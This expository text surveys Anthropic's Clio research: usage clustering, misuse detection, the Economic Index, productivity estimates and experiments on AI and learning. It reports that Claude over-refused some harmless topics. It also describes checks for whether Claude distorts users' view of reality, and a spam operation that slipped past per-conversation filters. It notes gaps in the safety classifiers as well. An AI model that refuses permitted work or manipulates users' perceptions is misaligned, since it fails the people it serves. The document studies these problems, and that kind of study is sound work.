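The team ran Clio on one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at 10.4 per cent of conversations, followed by content creation (9.2), academic research and writing (7.2), and education and career development (7.1). The ten largest categories made up about 61 per cent. Among the thousands of smaller clusters were dream interpretation, crossword hints and requests for Claude to run Dungeons & Dragons games. Chinese speakers asked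 for crime and mystery fiction at 4.4 times the base rate, and conversations about elderly care were unusually common in Japanese.

The sample excluded business customers, and other companies' users may behave differently. The sample still gives a much better idea of what to study than a list researchers come up with without looking at real conversations. The Economic Index later used Clio to match conversations to occupations.

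### Finding misuse

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy audit, and authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Marta therefore loses some of the four layers of protection she has in a research run. Anthropic limits access to a small number of people and says it does not ban anyone automatically because of a cluster.

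Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post that announced the system, gives the best example of what this makes possible. In late September 2024, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless and broke no rule, so a filter that examined conversations one at a time would have found nothing to stop. Clio grouped the conversations into one large cluster, staff investigated, and Anthropic removed the accounts as a coordinated spam operation. A test before release could hardly have found this, because the abuse lay in the number of accounts and not in anything Claude wrote.

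The team also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation was, and the team compared each cluster's average rating with how often the classifiers had flagged it. The two measures correlated fairly well, at 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged people who wanted help with their own CVs, presumably because CVs are full of personal details, and had also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31 per cent of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

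Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as the truth in this comparison, so they used another model's output to judge which classifier was wrong. On the 200 conversations that people also rated, Claude's ratings and theirs had a rank correlation of 0.84. That is high enough for finding clusters that deserve a closer look, which is how the team used the ratings, but not for estimating exact error rates.

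Clio can also reveal where Claude refuses too much. In a recorded discussion between Tamkin, Ganguli, Esin Durmus and Miles McCain, one of them explained that the company looks for harmless topics with high refusal rates. To avoid training on users' conversations, it then hires people to write new training examples on those topics and generates others artificially. Willison quotes this explanation without saying which of the four gave it.

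Clio is less able to detect rare events. If a single person is planning something terrible, their conversations won't form a cluster, and they might spread the work over several companies' models. Clio also can't establish what someone intends, or show that a kind of misuse isn't happening.

Researchers can find rarer problems if they define them beforehand and have a model check every conversation. Anthropic did this with about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that Claude might undermine people's judgement. The most common severe form was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, or more than 1,000 in the sample. But like tests, this approach finds only the problems that researchers thought to look for.

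### Values and emotional support

Clio became the basis of much of the team's later research, including work by Kunal Handa on how students use Claude. It also changed how the team studied values. The earlier GlobalOpinionQA study, led by Durmus, gave survey questions to a model and warned that the model's answers might not fairly represent opinion around the world. Researchers can use a survey to compare a model with people in different countries, but few users ask Claude survey questions. *Values in the Wild* instead examined the values Claude expresses in real conversations, including those in which it resists what a user wants.

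Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), on which Tamkin was the fourth of 15 authors, began with about 4.5 million conversations. The team removed requests for stories and other content, then kept the conversations in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic role-play for themselves. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9 per cent. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent of all conversations. Even a low percentage can represent many people when a product has millions of users, and the percentages would presumably be very different for an app designed for companionship.

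Claude pushed back in fewer than 10 per cent of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as a request for dangerous weight-loss advice. The team also compared the tone of each user's first three messages with the last three, and found that it typically became slightly more positive. This is weak evidence that the conversations helped. People often begin by describing a problem and then discuss it more neutrally, which would produce the same pattern even if they felt no better. The team did not follow users over time, so it could not study the more serious worry of emotional dependence.

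All of Clio's results have the same limitation. Clio can show that Marta asked for an email, but not whether she sent it or whether she kept her bakery. McCain told Field that this leaves the team "to sort of guess what the actual impact on society will be". Anthropic has since built a tool that has Claude interview people about what they do with its answers.

### Letting outsiders in

In all of this research, Anthropic is studying its own product. Ganguli told Field that leadership had always supported the team, and the team published the failures of Anthropic's own classifiers. But its work needs the company's approval, and for a long time outsiders could not use the same data to study questions Anthropic had not chosen.

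In 2026 Anthropic tried to change this with a pilot programme, which it described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. By then the company had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights", and Tamkin had moved to its alignment team. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

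The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people handed Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford group found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, though this doesn't show which caused which. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

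The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, and the company released the clusters for anyone to study. Anthropic kept the right to review the work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude. It removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the clusters in each study, and dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading results. Anthropic also chose groups it already knew and trusted.

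These terms are fairly generous and give outsiders a say in what to ask, but they don't let outsiders check the answers. The researchers never saw Claude's conversations, so they had to test their questions on WildChat, and some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Stanford's finding about consequential work depends on Claude's judgement of what counts as consequential, and only someone with access to the conversations could tell how often Claude was right.

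## AI at work: the Economic Index and an experiment on learning

Clio groups conversations by whatever topics appear in them. Economists who study automation usually start with a job's individual tasks, because a machine may take over one and leave the rest to people. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists nearly 20,000 such tasks. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first paper in the Economic Index series, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used Clio to match conversations to these tasks. Tamkin proposed the idea and led the design of the methods.

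### From a conversation to an occupation

Marta, the baker, asked Claude for an email to her landlord. A small model first checks whether her conversation might involve an occupational task, and drops it if not. Claude then picks the O*NET task that fits best. The full list of 19,530 tasks was too long for Claude's input, so the team arranged it as a tree, with 12 branches at the top and 474 below them, and Claude chooses one option at each level. Marta's email would probably be classified as preparing letters, memos and other documents, which O*NET lists as a task of executive secretaries. It would therefore add to the figures for secretaries and for office and administrative support, although Marta is a baker. When several occupations share a task, each gets an equal part of the count.

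Claude also labels how she worked. Two patterns count as automation: "directive", where the user hands over the whole task, and "feedback loop", where the user mostly reports results, such as error messages. Refining a draft together, learning about a subject, and asking Claude to check one's own work all count as augmentation. Marta's conversation is automation if she sends the first draft and augmentation if she asks for a softer tone. The labels don't show whether anyone's job is at risk, because they apply even to people like Marta, who never employed a secretary.

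The boundary between automation and augmentation is also unstable. In the June report of the series, Anthropic (2026) illustrates a feedback loop with a user who has Claude edit an email and then make it more casual. By the 2025 definitions, that looks like refining a draft, which would count as augmentation. Small changes in the split from one report to the next may therefore mean little.

The main analysis used one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai in one week of December 2024. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2 per cent of them, though about 4 per cent of American workers hold such jobs. Arts, design and media came second with 10.3 per cent. Augmentation made up 57 per cent of conversations and automation 43 per cent.

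In about 36 per cent of occupations, people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks, and in 4 per cent they used it for at least three-quarters. These figures measure only how many tasks involved AI, not how much people used it for each one, because a task counted once it appeared in 15 conversations from five accounts. Physical therapists reached the one-quarter mark through questions about research and patient education, some of which may have come from patients. More tasks would also count in a larger sample, even if people used AI in the same way.

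The team checked Claude's labels by hand on 150 conversations. Reviewers accepted 95 per cent of the choices at the top of the tree and 86 per cent at the bottom, and agreed with 91 per cent of the labels for how people worked. The team then repeated the analysis by matching whole Clio clusters to tasks. Results from the two methods had correlations of at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories, but only 0.70 for occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. The finding that computing dominates is therefore solid, but the 36 per cent figure is weaker because it depends on which individual tasks appear.

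### What the later reports added

The first paper left out business customers and treated all countries together. *Uneven geographic and enterprise AI adoption* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, September 2025) covered business use and compared countries. Tamkin was one of its three lead authors. Software engineering was the most common use in almost every country and American state, but local differences were large. In Brazil, for example, people used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average, according to Anthropic's summary.

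Many businesses use Claude through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. In the January 2026 report, *Economic Primitives*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, again including Tamkin, found that this use was mostly automation, while augmentation still made up just over half of conversations on Claude.ai. Some of the difference is unsurprising, since an API request may not involve a person who could discuss a draft with Claude.

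For the January report, Anthropic also had Claude answer a set of questions about each conversation. The questions covered five things: the complexity of the task, the skills of the user and the AI, the purpose (work, study or personal), how much Claude decided for itself, and whether it succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). According to a summary of the results, *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), Claude estimated that it sped up tasks that need a college education by a factor of 12, and high-school-level tasks by a factor of 9. It also estimated that it succeeded at 66 per cent of the college-level tasks.

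Other researchers led the March 2026 report. The results in the June report, the latest, depend heavily on the product. When people wrote a blog post in Claude's chat app or in Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its tool for programmers, the median session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. The same model also had more freedom in Claude Code. A rise in automation could therefore come from people moving to a different product. Personal conversations made up around 35 per cent of chat and Cowork use on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

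### From minutes saved to economic growth

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Tamkin and Peter McCrory, estimates how much time Claude saves people at work. Counts of conversations don't measure this, because one report may take five minutes and another five days. Tamkin and McCrory had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work in each without AI, and how many minutes the user had spent on it with AI. They then took the median for each O*NET task. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude reduced the time by about 80 per cent. Savings ranged from 20 per cent for checking diagnostic images to about 96 per cent for some curriculum planning, which fell from 4.5 hours to 11 minutes.

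Tamkin and McCrory checked the first number in two ways. They reworded the question, which changed Claude's answers little, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.93. They also gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates.

That is a good result for a model with so little context, but the test mainly measures whether Claude can tell long tasks from short ones. A model that doubled every duration would still rank the tasks perfectly but would exaggerate the time saved, and Claude did tend to overestimate. No one checked the second number, the minutes spent with Claude, against measured times.

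To get from tasks to the whole economy, Tamkin and McCrory used Hulten's theorem, a standard result by which a gain in one part of the economy raises total output roughly in proportion to that part's share:

total gain ≈ Σₜ wₜ · ln(Tₜ / Aₜ)

Here Tₜ is the time task t takes without AI, Aₜ is the time it takes with AI, and wₜ is the task's share of all wages. To find wₜ, they multiplied an occupation's share of national wages by the share of working time its workers spend on the task. Claude also estimated the share of working time. They counted tasks that did not appear in the sample as having no gain.

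METR (2026) gives a short version of the calculation. Tasks for which people regularly use Claude make up about 11 per cent of wages. Cutting the time these tasks take by 80 per cent makes them five times as fast, and 0.11 × ln 5 is about 0.18. Spread over ten years, that adds about 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, which has averaged 1.8 per cent since 2019.

Tamkin and McCrory did not present this figure as a forecast. It assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that the models never improve. Slower adoption would lower the figure, and better models would raise it. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the second assumption is false.

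The 80 per cent saving is more doubtful. Claude was instructed to include relevant work outside the chat, such as running code, but could only guess how long that took. Earlier randomised trials, mostly with older models, found savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 per cent, and one found that AI slowed people down. With a saving of 40 per cent, the same calculation gives only about 0.6 points a year. The estimate would also fall, from 1.8 points to about 1.2, if a third of attempts failed and saved nothing.

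METR also doubts that the conversations represent the work people did before AI. Suppose an engineer spends four hours writing four documents and four hours writing four pieces of code, and AI halves the time for code. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33 per cent. But the engineer may use the saved time to write four more pieces of code. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 12 hours, so by this measure the gain is 50 per cent. The engineer wrote the extra code partly because code had become quicker to write, so the increase in value lies somewhere between the two figures.

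Using O*NET's fixed list of tasks ought to avoid this problem, and could even make the estimate too low. But each O*NET task covers many different pieces of work. People may have Claude translate articles they would never have paid a translator for, and a fivefold speed-up on those doesn't mean translators do their old work five times as fast. METR therefore thinks the estimate is probably too high. The objection is convincing, though METR doesn't say how much too high the estimate is.

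### An experiment on learning a new skill

Someone who finishes a task faster may learn less from it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do one job while it waits for another. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior in its summary, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

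Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 people to work with or without an AI assistant, 26 in each group. Both groups could read instructions and search the web. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed every second while other functions ran, and retrieving records and handling missing ones. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see the participant's code, and could write a correct solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and explaining Trio's concepts.

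In the first pilot study, 35 per cent of the control group used AI even though they were supposed to work without it. About a quarter still did after clearer warnings, so Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

In the main study, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the control group 67 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 17 per cent is a gap in percentage points. It may be slightly too large, since the paper gives the raw difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 per cent of the total. The effect was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and fairly large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The control group had met more errors while working, a median of three against one in the AI group, and had to resolve them without AI.

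The AI group finished in about 23 minutes, compared with about 25 for the control group, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The time limit may hide part of the benefit, because four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it. In the last pilot, AI did save significant time. Several people in the pilot's control group had struggled with ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about it for the main study.

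They also watched the recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how people had used the assistant:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
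| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked about concepts scored about as well as the control group. But these groups were very small, and participants chose their own approach, so stronger programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment shows that access to the assistant reduced learning on average, but it only suggests that asking about concepts might prevent this.

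Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when AI writes their code, but disputes the finding on speed. Half of the AI group retyped at least some of the AI's code instead of pasting it. He calculates that without them, the AI users were 25 per cent faster. This isn't a fair estimate of AI's effect, because excluding people based on their behaviour undoes the random assignment, but it does show how much time retyping can waste. He also objects to the use of GPT-4o, which was already an old model, though this matters less for learning because GPT-4o could solve both tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write and run code on their own to reduce learning further, but they did not test one.

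Goedecke's better argument is that people who work faster do more tasks, so they may learn as much in total. If a programmer learns 75 per cent as much from each task, they need to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount. A one-hour experiment can't show whether that happens over a year, or how much people remember later. It also can't show how people would behave if their job depended on knowing Trio, because these participants received a flat $150 and were told to work fast.

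In its summary, Anthropic reconciles the experiment with the earlier study's 80 per cent time saving by saying that the earlier study covered tasks for which people already had the skills. Tamkin and McCrory had no way to know this, because they asked how long a competent professional would take, and the actual user might have been a beginner.

### Why conversation records miss the effect

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, calls the missing information the stock-formation gap. Usage data mostly show people using a stock of skills they already have, and don't show whether new skills are forming. If K₀ is what someone can do without help at the start, and K₁ is what they can do without help later, learning is

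ΔK = K₁ − K₀

A conversation record contains neither number. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group's records would have shown 26 people completing the second task, but the loss appeared only in a quiz taken without AI. The control group would have left no records.

Anthropic tried to fill part of the gap in its June 2026 report by surveying about 9,700 Claude users and linking their answers to their usage. About 68 per cent said they learned more with AI, and people who automated more were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that people can lose skills without noticing. The respondents were also far from typical workers, since about 30 per cent worked in computing and only 12 per cent were women. Fan proposes linking consenting users' usage records to tests they take without AI, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

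Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, ran an experiment that measured both K₀ and K₁. In it, 124 people used logical clues to put six objects in order, first without help, then for 20 minutes with or without help, and then without help again. The "AI" was a button that revealed the correct place of one object. Each use deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another, and a third group had no button.

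Participants tended to improve with practice. The group without help gained 1.95 correct objects per minute, the group with expensive help 1.66, and the group with cheap help 1.32. This order is consistent with help reducing learning, but the evidence for a difference between the no-help and cheap-help groups was weak (one-sided p < 0.10). The groups ended up equally accurate, though the cheap-help group was significantly slower. The effect may look small partly because 33 of the 82 people with a help button never pressed it.

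Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help. The number of requests made no clear difference after accounting for this share and for initial ability. These results resemble the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's table and have the same weakness, since nobody assigned people to think for longer.

A trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Fan describes, gives better evidence that the form of help matters. About a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. The ordinary tutor raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered later exam scores by 17 per cent. The hint version raised practice scores by 127 per cent without detectably lowering exam scores. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, which Fan also cites,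 people given access to an assistant scored higher when they later worked without it, and most of the gain remained a week later.
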